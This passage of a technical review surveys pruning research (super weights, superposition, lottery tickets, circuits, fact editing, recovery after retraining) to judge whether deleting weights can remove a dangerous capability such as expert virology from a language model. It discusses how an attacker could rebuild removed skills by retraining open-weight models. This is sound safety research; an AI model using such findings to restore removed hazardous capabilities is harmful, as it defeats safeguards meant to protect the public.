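One reason so many weights can be removed is that they are correlated. In the first layer of an image network, the weight for one pixel is usually close to a weighted average of the weights for neighboring pixels. Denil and colleagues could reconstruct whole features of trained networks from a small random selection of their weights. Setting scattered weights in such a feature to zero destroys little information, because the missing values can be estimated from the remaining ones. Denil and colleagues studied image and speech networks, so their results don't show how far this holds for language models.

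Many neurons also output zero much of the time. A neuron's output is called its activation, and a weight that multiplies an activation of zero contributes nothing. Han and colleagues found that, on average, 64% of activations in VGG-16 were above zero, but in the last convolutional layer only 19% were. The next layer, which takes those activations as input, could lose 96% of its weights.

Large models have more capacity than most inputs need. *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (2026) kept every expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B but let the router use fewer of them per token. The average score over 11 tests was 67.5 with the usual eight experts, 66.8 with six, 62.1 with four and 22.7 with two.

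Training seems to create some of this slack. Michel and colleagues pruned a small translation model at different stages of its training. Early in training, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed. By the tenth pass through the data, the model had developed a group of unimportant heads, and they could remove up to 40% of all heads while keeping 85% to 90% of the original score.

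### Super weights

Redundancy is very uneven. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that deleting one particular weight from Llama-7B reduces the model's output to gibberish. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. As a control, they kept that weight and deleted the 7,000 largest others, including some larger than it. Accuracy fell only to 69.2%. They call such weights super weights and list one to six for each model.

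A super weight sits in an early layer, where it multiplies an already large input and produces an enormous activation. Later layers add to the running total without canceling this value, so it persists through the model whatever the prompt is. Deleting the weight shifts probability toward common filler words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigned "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top choice was "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the large activation by hand recovered about 42% of the lost quality, so the loss of that activation explains only part of the damage. Qiu proposes in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models* that such outliers set the scale for the other values. Language models repeatedly divide their internal values by a measure of those values' overall size, and one huge value dominates that measure, so removing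 it would rescale all the others.

Removing a few particular experts can also severely damage a mixture-of-experts model. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that deleting three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B raised its perplexity to 59.86 and left it repeating itself and unable to reason.

It is unclear whether all large language models have super weights. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) deleted the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for five models, and perplexity rose sharply in all five. They then deleted the largest weights in five other models, saw no measurable effect, and concluded that not all models have super weights. But Yu and colleagues had located super weights by the activations they produce, and had already shown that a weight's size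 is a poor guide. The second group of models may therefore have super weights that were not among those deleted.

Super weights are a bad target for removing a capability because all of a model's abilities depend on them. In OLMo-1B, Subramanian and colleagues found that the same nine weights produced the largest activations for each of 1,000 random passages. The critical experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B are also nearly the same for ordinary text, math and code. Yet a method that ranked weights only by how much deleting them raised the loss on a forget set could rank super weights first, since deleting one would raise that loss enormously.

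### What an average score can conceal

When deleting weights lowers a network's accuracy by four points, every ability may have slipped a little or a few may have collapsed. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) tested which happens in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* They trained 30 image classifiers without pruning and 30 at each of four levels of sparsity, gradually deleting the smallest weights during training. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they tested whether accuracy had changed by significantly more or less than the overall average. They also counted the images for which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned networks.

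| Weights deleted | Overall accuracy | Classes that departed from the average | Images with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

The 30% row is probably mostly noise. At the study's significance threshold, about 50 classes in 1,000 would appear affected by chance. Merely storing the weights with fewer digits, which left accuracy at 76.65%, produced 58 such classes and 2,019 changed answers. The effects at 70% and 90% are far too large to be noise. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated.

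Hooker and colleagues had 85 people label 1,230 images without knowing which ones pruning had affected. About 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. The affected images were also more likely to show several objects (59% against 40%) or to have a wrong or inadequate label (20% against 9%). Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning sacrifices the "long tail" of less frequent cases. The unpruned network classified only 39.8% of the affected images correctly, so it was already unreliable on part of that tail. The loss of fine distinctions still looks real, and training on the full dataset during pruning did not prevent it.

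Language models show a similar pattern within a single subject, losing more on hard problems than on easy ones. When *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* cut Qwen3-30B-A3B from eight experts per token to three, its score on grade-school math problems fell from 94.4 to 88.5. On the much harder problems of the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong high school students, it fell from 61.4 to 31.1. Someone who tested only the easy problems would conclude that the model's math was nearly intact. Similarly, the best method in *OMP-MoE* lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's average score by about four points, but its MMLU score fell from 77.8 to 60.5 while its score on an easy science exam did not change.

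The measured damage also depends on the format of the test. Deleting the super weights of OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, yet its accuracy on the easy science exam fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. As Subramanian and colleagues point out, a model that can no longer write properly can often still pick the least unlikely of four answers. A model can also fail a knowledge test completely and still predict ordinary text well. When Gromov and colleagues deleted more and more layers from their models and briefly fine-tuned them, loss on web text rose slowly and steadily, with no jump at the point where MMLU accuracy dropped to chance.

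### Recalled facts and in-context learning

A language model can answer a question from facts stored in its weights or from information in the prompt. Using the prompt this way, including learning a new task from examples in it, is called in-context learning. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) tests whether pruning affects the two equally. The researchers pruned models with up to 33 billion weights using SparseGPT, without retraining, and measured the largest share of weights they could remove while keeping average accuracy within 5% of its original value.

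| Task | Where the answer comes from | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions alone | Weights | 30–40% |
| Factual questions with a supporting passage | Passage, possibly weights | 50–60% |
| Questions with a passage that contradicts the real answer | Passage | 70% |
| Classifying lists of numbers by a rule, given 32 examples | Examples in the prompt | 60–70% |

The passage in the third task gives a made-up answer, so a model has to read it to succeed, whereas in the second task it might have recalled the answer from training. The fourth task requires more than copying, because the model has to infer a rule and apply it to a new case. Jin and colleagues also tested a harder version of the fourth task, in case the original was so easy that even a badly damaged model could do it, and found the same result.

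Models that were small from the start show the same difference. An OPT model with 13 billion weights was more than 5% less accurate at recalling facts than one with 30 billion, but a model with 6.7 billion could still answer from a passage nearly as well as the 30-billion-weight model. This suggests that the difference comes from having fewer weights, not from pruning itself. Jin and colleagues conjecture that the number of weights needed to store facts grows in proportion to the number of independent facts, whereas one small mechanism for learning from context can serve many tasks.

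Later results mostly agree, but none repeats the experiment exactly. In one test by Tseng and colleagues, deleting 10% of the experts in Qwen3.5-122B lowered its score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, from 30.2 to between 16 and 21, depending on the method. Its score on grade-school math went from 90.9 to between 85 and 91. However, they chose the experts using samples of programming work, which would make experts that store unrelated facts look unimportant. This objection applies less to *OMP-MoE*, which used Wikipedia text and still found that scores fell sharply on MMLU, a test that relies heavily on knowledge.

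Deleting layers can produce the opposite order. When Gromov and colleagues removed layers from Llama-2-70B, its scores on grade-school math and commonsense reasoning declined immediately, while its MMLU score held up until they had removed about 40% of the layers. They infer that the earlier layers are important for storing knowledge and the deeper ones for reasoning. MMLU is also multiple-choice, which makes it an easier test of memory than the open questions that Jin and colleagues used. The two studies are still compatible, because weight pruning thins out every layer, including those that hold facts, whereas deleting deep layers removes later steps of the calculation and leaves the earlier layers whole.

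There is less evidence that one subject is lost before another. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) reports that a model could lose about half its experts and still match its original score, and that the pattern was similar in every subject category. The text sample used to choose the experts was deliberately general, and the paper says specialized samples might reveal differences. Still, this evidence suggests that general pruning would not damage a model's knowledge of virology much sooner than its knowledge of history.

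### Consequences for removing a capability

Pruning a model heavily in the hope of removing a dangerous skill is a poor strategy. In tests by Jin and colleagues, models could still learn a rule from examples at 60% sparsity, well past the point where their recall of facts had deteriorated. A dangerous skill that relies on such general abilities would be among the last to be lost, and by then the model would have lost much of its value to legitimate users.

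Rare facts are a more promising target because it takes less deletion to damage them. If each independent fact needs its own weights, removing some facts might also leave general skills mostly intact. But a model that can no longer recall a fact can still use it if the prompt contains it. Deleting hazardous facts therefore gives much more protection when they are hard to find elsewhere than when a search engine can supply them.

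The usual pairing of WMDP and MMLU can also miss side effects. Llama-2-70B scored almost the same on MMLU after losing a third of its layers, although its math had already deteriorated. A better check would score skills separately, include rare and difficult cases, and require the model to write answers as well as choose among options.

Jha's coding models show that choosing which parts to delete can control where much of the damage falls. However, Jha wanted to keep one skill and could let the others get worse. Removing a dangerous capability requires keeping all the others, including rare ones that nobody thought to put in the retain set.

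## Is a skill held in particular weights?

In ordinary networks, a skill is only loosely tied to particular weights. It typically depends on many neurons, each of which typically contributes to many unrelated skills. Different sets of weights in the same network can also produce the same behavior, so deleting one set doesn't show that the skill is gone. Researchers can train networks whose simple skills each depend on a few connections that people can interpret, but so far these networks are small and take a lot of compute to train.

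### Distributed representation

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes two ways to store knowledge in a network. The simplest is a local representation, which gives each item its own neuron. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern of activity over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in the patterns for many items. When a pattern is inactive, the network keeps only the connection strengths that can recreate it. Each connection helps to recreate many patterns, so no one can point to the place that holds a particular item.

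Learning a new item must not wipe out the old ones, so it changes a very large number of weights very slightly. Suppose it changes 10,000 weights, and each change pushes the output by 0.001 in the right direction for the new item, for a total of 10. For an unrelated item, about half of the changes help and half hurt, so they mostly cancel and the total is typically around 0.1. This also makes removal difficult, because deleting 100 of the 10,000 weights would take away only 1% of the new item's support, along with whatever those weights contributed to other items.

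Similar items have similar patterns, so a change to one carries over to the others. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions automatically raises its estimate that gorillas do. This is usually an advantage, but it complicates removal, because a network that has lost a fact may still be able to guess it from similar cases. Hinton and colleagues saw no sharp distinction between remembering an item and plausibly reconstructing it.

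They did expect very different kinds of content, such as mental images and sentence structures, to occupy separate modules, with distributed patterns inside each. They described this as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale." If language models work this way, finding the region that holds a skill should be much easier than finding weights that serve only that skill.

### Superposition

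*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explained why one neuron might serve several features. A feature is a property of the input that the network detects, such as a curve in an image or a mention of a particular person. The paper treats each feature as a direction in a space with one axis per neuron. Two neurons allow only two directions at right angles, so only two features can be fully separate. A network can store more features than it has neurons if their directions overlap, which the paper calls superposition. The overlap causes interference, because when one feature is active, others appear weakly active too. Most features are absent from most inputs, so they rarely interfere with each other.

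Their toy network squeezes a list of features $x$ into a smaller number of neurons $h$ and then tries to recover the original list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \operatorname{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature, and $b$ is an adjustable offset. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which filters out some of the interference. Elhage and colleagues trained this network with five features and two neurons. When every feature was always active, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

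Three equally important features that are rarely active form a triangle in two neurons, which is small enough to work by hand. One such arrangement, with no offset, is

$$A = (0.97,\ 0.26), \qquad B = (-0.71,\ 0.71), \qquad C = (-0.26,\ -0.97)$$

If feature A is present, neuron 1 takes the value 0.97 and neuron 2 takes the value 0.26. To test for a feature, the network multiplies these values by that feature's own two numbers, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. The test for A gives 1. The tests for B and C each give −0.5, which becomes 0. The intact network therefore recovers any single feature perfectly. Deleting neuron 1 changes the readings as follows:

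| Feature present | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |

Suppose A is the dangerous feature. Neuron 1 carries most of A, and deleting it cuts A's reading from 1 to 0.07. But this also halves B, and the network now registers A as a weak B. Some of A also remains, because neuron 2 still takes the value 0.26 whenever A is present, and later layers could learn to amplify that signal. Deleting neuron 2 as well would eliminate A, B and C.

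Removing a direction is more precise than removing a neuron. Subtracting the part of the neurons' activity that lies along A's direction brings A's reading to exactly 0 and leaves B and C at 0.75 each, with no confusion between them. This requires knowing A's direction, and B and C still lose a quarter of their strength because their directions overlap with A's.

Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their toy results extend to real networks, but some evidence from language models is consistent with them. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites experiments in which early layers tended to hold many features in superposition, while middle layers had some neurons dedicated to a single high-level feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that rare features are natural candidates for superposition and that frequent ones may need cleaner directions.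 Expert virology is rare in ordinary text, so the features that represent it probably overlap with others.

The toy networks also tended to place features at right angles if they occur together and to overlap them if they never do. If real models do the same, deleting neurons used for a dangerous topic would do much of its damage to unrelated topics. A retain set of closely related harmless material could miss that damage.

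### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Even if neurons have many uses, a small share of a network's weights might be enough to learn a task. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that a randomly initialized network contains a small subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone, in no more training steps. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket because its weights happen to start at values that suit training. Their procedure for finding one is:

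1. Give a network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the smallest weights, usually 10% to 20% of those remaining in each layer.
4. Rewind the surviving weights to their saved starting values.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the network is as sparse as desired.

Ordinary pruning keeps the trained values of the surviving weights, while rewinding discards those values and keeps only the choice of which weights survive. In LeNet, a digit recognizer with 266,000 weights, a rewound subnetwork with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. Accuracy didn't fall below the full network's until fewer than 3.6% of the weights were left.

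Frankle and Carbin ran two controls. In one, they kept the same surviving connections but gave them new random starting values. These networks learned more slowly, and their accuracy fell below the original network's when 21.1% of the weights were left, compared with 2.9% for winning tickets. In the other, they chose the surviving connections at random, and the sparser the network, the slower it learned and the less accurate it became. A ticket's success depends on both its connections and their starting values. The ticket's weights also moved further during training than other weights did, so their starting values weren't simply close to their final ones.

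The original procedure had trouble with larger networks. Frankle and Carbin found tickets in two deeper image classifiers, VGG-19 and ResNet-18, only when they used small learning steps, at least early in training. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues pruned ResNet-50, a larger classifier trained on ImageNet, reset its remaining weights to their starting values and retrained it. It reached 73.7% accuracy, 2.4 points below the full network and barely above the 73.1% of a randomly pruned one. *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) had already introduced the solution, which was to reset the weights to their values from a few percent of the way into training.

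| Network | Images | Rewound to | Smallest share of weights found to match the full network | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Digits | Start | 3.6% | Frankle and Carbin |
| VGG-19 | Small photographs | Start | 1.5% | Frankle and Carbin |
| ResNet-18 | Small photographs | Start | 11.8% | Frankle and Carbin |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 4.4% of training | 30% | *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* |
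| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 3.5% of training | 30% | *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* |
| SqueezeNet | ImageNet | 6.6% of training | 50% | *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* |

To explain why the rewinding point matters, Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of the same subnetwork on the same data in different random orders. They measured the error of networks whose weights lay on the straight line between the two results. If the error stayed flat along the line, the order of the data had not led the copies to different solutions. At high sparsity, subnetworks matched the full network only when they passed this test. For ResNet-50, they began to pass it about 5.5% of the way into training. In larger networks, then, the subnetworks seem to become trainable early in training rather than being trainable from the start.

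A winning ticket is a set of weights from which training can build a skill, which is different from where a trained network holds it. A network can also have many such sets. In VGG-16, even randomly chosen subnetworks with about 17% of the weights could match the full network's accuracy to within 0.2 points, and two such subnetworks would have mostly different weights. Deleting one ticket from a network like this would leave plenty of other weights from which training could rebuild the skill.

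### Subnetworks that work without training

In the strong form of the hypothesis, the weights need no training. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, gave every weight in a random network a score and used only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. They adjusted the scores by gradient descent to lower the loss, changing which weights the network used but not the weights' values.

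They applied this to Wide ResNet-50, an image classifier with 69 million weights. A subnetwork with 30% of its random weights classified 73.3% of ImageNet images correctly, the same as a trained ResNet-34 of about the same size. The full Wide ResNet-50 reaches 78.1% when trained. The random weights in each layer all had the same magnitude, and only their signs were random. With more conventional random weights, the subnetwork's accuracy was 68%. A random network's output is meaningless when every weight is used, so the subnetwork's ability comes entirely from which weights were kept.

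Good subnetworks exist because there are so many to choose from. A network with just 100 weights has about $10^{29}$ subnetworks that keep 50 of those weights. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) found similar subnetworks for machine translation in a transformer, the design on which language models are based. When given trained word representations, the subnetworks achieved 98% and 92% of the scores of trained transformers on two translation datasets.

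Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proved that this works in general. Take any target network $F$ with $l$ layers and weights of limited size. A random network with $2l$ layers, if it is wide enough, almost certainly contains a subnetwork $\widetilde{G}$ such that

$$\sup_{x} \lvert \widetilde{G}(x) - F(x) \rvert \le \epsilon$$

In words, the two networks' outputs differ by at most $\epsilon$ on every allowed input. The proof builds the subnetwork one weight at a time. Suppose the target has a weight of 0.37 and an error of 0.01 is acceptable. A random number between −1 and 1 has a 1% chance of being close enough, so 500 random weights have a better than 99% chance of including a match. The construction keeps that match, deletes the rest and moves on to the next target weight. The random network has extra layers because the construction uses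 two random layers to imitate each layer of the target.

The original proof requires an enormous random network, whose width grows with the fifth power of the target network's width. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020) cut the excess to a logarithmic factor by letting several random weights add up to each target weight. Twenty random numbers have more than a million subsets, so the sum of some subset is likely to be very close to the target weight.

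The proof also depends on deleting individual weights. Malach and colleagues showed that deleting whole neurons from a random network with one hidden layer is no more powerful than training only its last layer, which is a much weaker method. Whoever holds a trained model can still change every weight, so this result doesn't mean that deleting neurons is a safer way to remove a skill.

### Why existence is not enough

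Taken literally, the theorem applies to dangerous skills as well as harmless ones. If a network with expert knowledge of virology is possible, a sufficiently large random network already contains a subnetwork with the same knowledge. An untrained network still poses no danger, because nobody can use the subnetwork without knowing which weights to keep.

Malach and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can be guaranteed to find the best subnetwork for every task. Ramanujan and colleagues did find good subnetworks in random networks, but their search made 100 passes through the full set of labeled training images, the same data that ordinary training uses. An attacker who had enough data to find a virology subnetwork in a random network could train a network on that data instead.

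The existence of another subnetwork that could carry a deleted skill therefore doesn't prove that removal has failed. It matters more whether the trained model contains an alternative that takes much less data or computation to reach than learning the skill from scratch. Theorems about random networks can't be used to establish this, so the evidence has to come from trained networks.

### Alternative circuits in trained networks

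Researchers who study how networks work internally often look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that produces a particular behavior. In very small networks, they can check every candidate. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several different circuits could each reproduce a network's behavior with zero error.

Networks with identical behavior can have different circuits. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), 30 small networks learned to report whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, and all reached 100% accuracy. To find the units that carried the answer, the researchers replaced the activity of a group of units with its activity on another input and checked whether the output changed to match. The smallest group that nearly always passed this test had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Finding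 the units behind a skill in one model may therefore be little help in finding them in another, even if the two models perform equally well.

For language models, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of neurons within selected groups. Alternative subsets that could do the same job were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. This is mildly encouraging for removing well-learned facts, but the search covered only neurons within each group, so it could have missed alternatives elsewhere in the model. The paper also reports that setting neurons to zero and replacing their activity with values from other inputs gave completely different results for the same neurons, so a neuron's apparent importance can depend on how it is disabled.

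In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), when circuits were made of large components, disabling one task's circuit damaged an unrelated task about as much as disabling the unrelated task's own circuit. The two circuits used mostly the same blocks of neurons. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, but they varied between examples of the same task, and the neurons that recurred across examples made up only a small fraction of each example's circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes evidence that different prompt templates for the same language task lead to systematically different circuits. A forget set with narrow phrasing could therefore identify only some of the neurons that a dangerous skill uses.

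### Locating a fact and editing it

An obvious plan for changing or removing a fact is to find the layer that stores it and edit the weights there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, using 652 facts that it knew. They located each fact by a method called causal tracing:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save the output of each layer. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%.
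2. Run it again with random noise added to the words "The Space Needle." The probability falls to 0.1%.
3. Repeat the noisy run, restoring the saved outputs of a few neighboring layers at a time. The more the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the more information about the fact those layers carry.

They then used an editing method called ROME to make the model give a chosen false answer, changing one layer's weights at a time. If tracing showed where to edit, the edit should have worked best in layers with a strong tracing effect. In most layers, the strength of the tracing effect had almost no correlation with the success of the edit, and in layer 6, the method's default, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this by only 0.1 percentage points.

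The pattern also held for other editing methods and for other goals, including erasing a fact by lowering the probability of the right answer. Across all the tests, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. The additional tests matter because ROME may have worked too well for the comparison to be informative on its own. Its average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict.

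Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers supply. Since all layers add to the same running total, a strong enough addition at one point could outweigh the rest. So an edit could succeed in a layer that doesn't hold the original fact, hiding that fact without deleting it.

Facts may still be held in particular weights. Causal tracing measures where information passes through the model's activity, and the weights that produce that information may be elsewhere. Hase and colleagues concluded that tracing and editing may be suited to different questions. They also tested only short English prompts about simple facts, in models no larger than GPT-J, so more complex skills might behave differently.

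### Weight-sparse transformers

The best evidence that skills can occupy a few identifiable weights comes from models trained to work that way. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron had few connections, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

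The OpenAI researchers then used pruning to find the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, freezing each removed part at its average activity instead of setting it to zero. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than equally capable circuits in an ordinary dense model with a similar training loss. They were sufficient for the tasks, since the model could still perform them with everything else frozen. They were also necessary, because performance fell severely when the researchers disabled the circuit and left the rest of the model intact.

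One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, and nine connections:

1. An early layer computes two signals. One is positive for any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the current position, where it determines the closing mark.

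The circuits also let the researchers predict mistakes. In another task, the model had to close a list with either one bracket or two. Its circuit estimated the depth of nesting by averaging a signal over all the preceding tokens. Gao and colleagues expected a very long list to dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that at least some of their mechanisms are similar.

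Isolating a skill in particular weights is much more difficult for larger models and harder skills. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. In more complex tasks, concepts were still partly spread over nodes that also had other functions, although less than in dense models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still describes models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge for this approach. The leading open-weight models have thousands of times as many.

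The evidence for ordinary dense models is weaker. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but that this is not true of dense models. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with translators between their internal activity. When they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, the dense model's choice of mark also changed sharply. The result is preliminary and the task was simple, but it suggests that a sparse model could help locate a skill in a dense one.

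Readable circuits are therefore possible, but ordinary training does little to encourage them. A developer could try to confine a dangerous skill to chosen weights during training, or look for weights in a finished model that matter mainly to that skill. Later sections cover both approaches. Even a complete map of a circuit would not guarantee that the skill could be removed permanently. Gao and colleagues showed that the circuits they found were necessary to the models as trained, but further training might build the same skill from other weights.

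## Why does a pruned network recover when it is trained again?

A pruned network recovers mostly because the surviving weights still hold much of what it learned, so retraining has less to do than the original training had. There are three routes to recovery, and they differ greatly in cost:

1. Other parts of the network compensate as soon as a part is gone, without any training.
2. Retraining reuses knowledge that is still in the surviving weights.
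3. Retraining teaches the task afresh, as it would to a network that had never learned it.

Testing a network right after a deletion shows the effect of immediate compensation in the score. Reuse and fresh learning are harder to tell apart because the score rises during retraining in both cases.

### Compensation without training

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion weights completing 1,209 factual prompts. They disabled one layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it gave on other prompts. For each attention layer, they compared how much the layer itself added to the score of the model's top answer with how far that score fell when they disabled the layer. The score should have fallen by at least the amount the layer had added, but for layers in the middle of the model it fell by much less, because later layers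 made up about 70% of the loss.

Among those later layers, another attention layer began to contribute more, an effect McGrath and colleagues named after the Hydra, the monster that grew new heads. Some late blocks of neurons, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it by less.

The second change can look like repair even though nothing has taken over the lost function. Suppose one component adds 10 points to the right answer's score and a later one always subtracts 40% of whatever the first adds, leaving 6 points. Deleting the first component also removes the 4-point subtraction, so the score falls by 6 points instead of 10. The other 4 points seem to have been restored, but the network has no backup for the deleted component.

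Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. Instead of deleting a component, they turned its signal down in steps. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal is weak and then jump, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $E$ is the later component's contribution to the right answer, $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal (1 is normal and 0 is none), "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and $\gamma$ is a fixed number, negative for a counterweight. In four models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 later components responded reliably to the signal, 52 of them as counterweights. Lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths also predicted the responses at strengths in between fairly well.

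Counterweights also fit how undamaged models behave. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, layers tend to cancel part of what the preceding layer added.

Some backups do seem to be real, though. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes attention heads that look irrelevant in an intact model and become important only once the main heads for a task are gone, as in the two-weight problem. Whether a component is a backup or a counterweight matters in practice, because only a backup can go on performing a removed skill.

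Immediate compensation may also weaken as models get larger. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) tested models with 410 million to 12 billion weights on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They disabled enough attention heads to cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 0.5 points. The smallest model made up the whole loss, while the largest made up about a quarter. They tested only one simple task, though. Size also can't be the only factor, because the 7-billion-weight model that McGrath and colleagues studied compensated strongly on factual recall.

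### Recovery from random damage

Immediate compensation ends before retraining starts, so it can't explain why scores keep rising afterward. The network may recover because good pruning methods delete only parts that didn't matter. *Recovering from Random Pruning* (Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2018) tested this explanation by deleting parts at random.

They used VGG-16, an image network that classified 69% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Working from the last layer to the first, they deleted the same share of each layer's filters (units that each detect one pattern across the picture) and fine-tuned for one epoch, a full pass through the data, before moving on. They then fine-tuned the whole network for 12 epochs on a random tenth of the training images.

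| Filters deleted | Accuracy, random choice | Accuracy, smallest filters deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 56.9% | 59.3% |
| 75% | 41.5% | 43.6% |

Of the six scoring methods, only deleting the smallest filters beat random choice at all three deletion levels. Fine-tuning on all the training images nearly erased even that small advantage, with 67.0% for random choice and 67.6% for the smallest filters at 50% deletion. When the network was fine-tuned for just 52 of the 1,000 classes, keeping the filters that mattered most to those classes did slightly worse than random choice after half the filters were deleted (79.5% against 82.0%).

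A network's recovery is therefore poor evidence that the deleted parts were unimportant. The speed of the recovery is a better clue to how it happened. In the final stage, accuracy peaked after about two epochs on a tenth of the data, far less training than such a network needs from scratch, which suggests that it reused what the remaining weights had already learned. But the networks had already been fine-tuned for an epoch after each layer was pruned, and Mittal and colleagues did not train a network of the same shape from random weights for comparison.

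### The from-scratch control

*Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2018) compared pruned and fine-tuned image classifiers with networks of the same shape that started from random weights and were trained normally. If the surviving weights held valuable knowledge, the pruned networks should have performed better.

For methods that remove whole filters or larger structures, keeping the trained weights did not improve final accuracy. A pruned ResNet-34 reached 72.6% on ImageNet after fine-tuning. The same architecture trained from scratch reached 72.8%, or 73.0% with a longer training run. Liu and colleagues concluded that the architecture found by pruning mattered more than the weights it kept.

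Deleting individual weights gave a different result on ImageNet. ResNet-50 reached 76.1% accuracy after losing 60% of its convolutional weights and being fine-tuned, but the same sparse network trained from scratch reached only 73.7%, or 74.9% with longer training.

Later papers dispute the result for filters too. Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned at the lowest learning rate of the original training, which changes the weights in very small steps, and on ImageNet they did so for only 20 epochs. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) reports that fine-tuning for 90 epochs with a better learning rate schedule beats training from scratch. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) also found that fine-tuning generally did better, and clearly so on ImageNet.

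For removing a capability, the amount of training in these experiments matters more than the final accuracy. Liu and colleagues trained their pruned networks for 20 epochs on ImageNet and their new networks for at least 90. Even where the two reached the same accuracy, starting from the surviving weights saved most of the training. These counts exclude the large network's original training, but a person who downloads an open-weight model gets that training free.

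### Retraining budgets for language models

*Small LLMs* repeats the control with language models. The researchers trained a model with the Llama-3.1-8B architecture on 200 billion tokens, deleted roughly half of it and retrained the rest on another 50 billion. They compared the result with models of the same shape as the pruned one that started from random weights. Some of these trained on the same 50 billion tokens, and others trained on all 250 billion.

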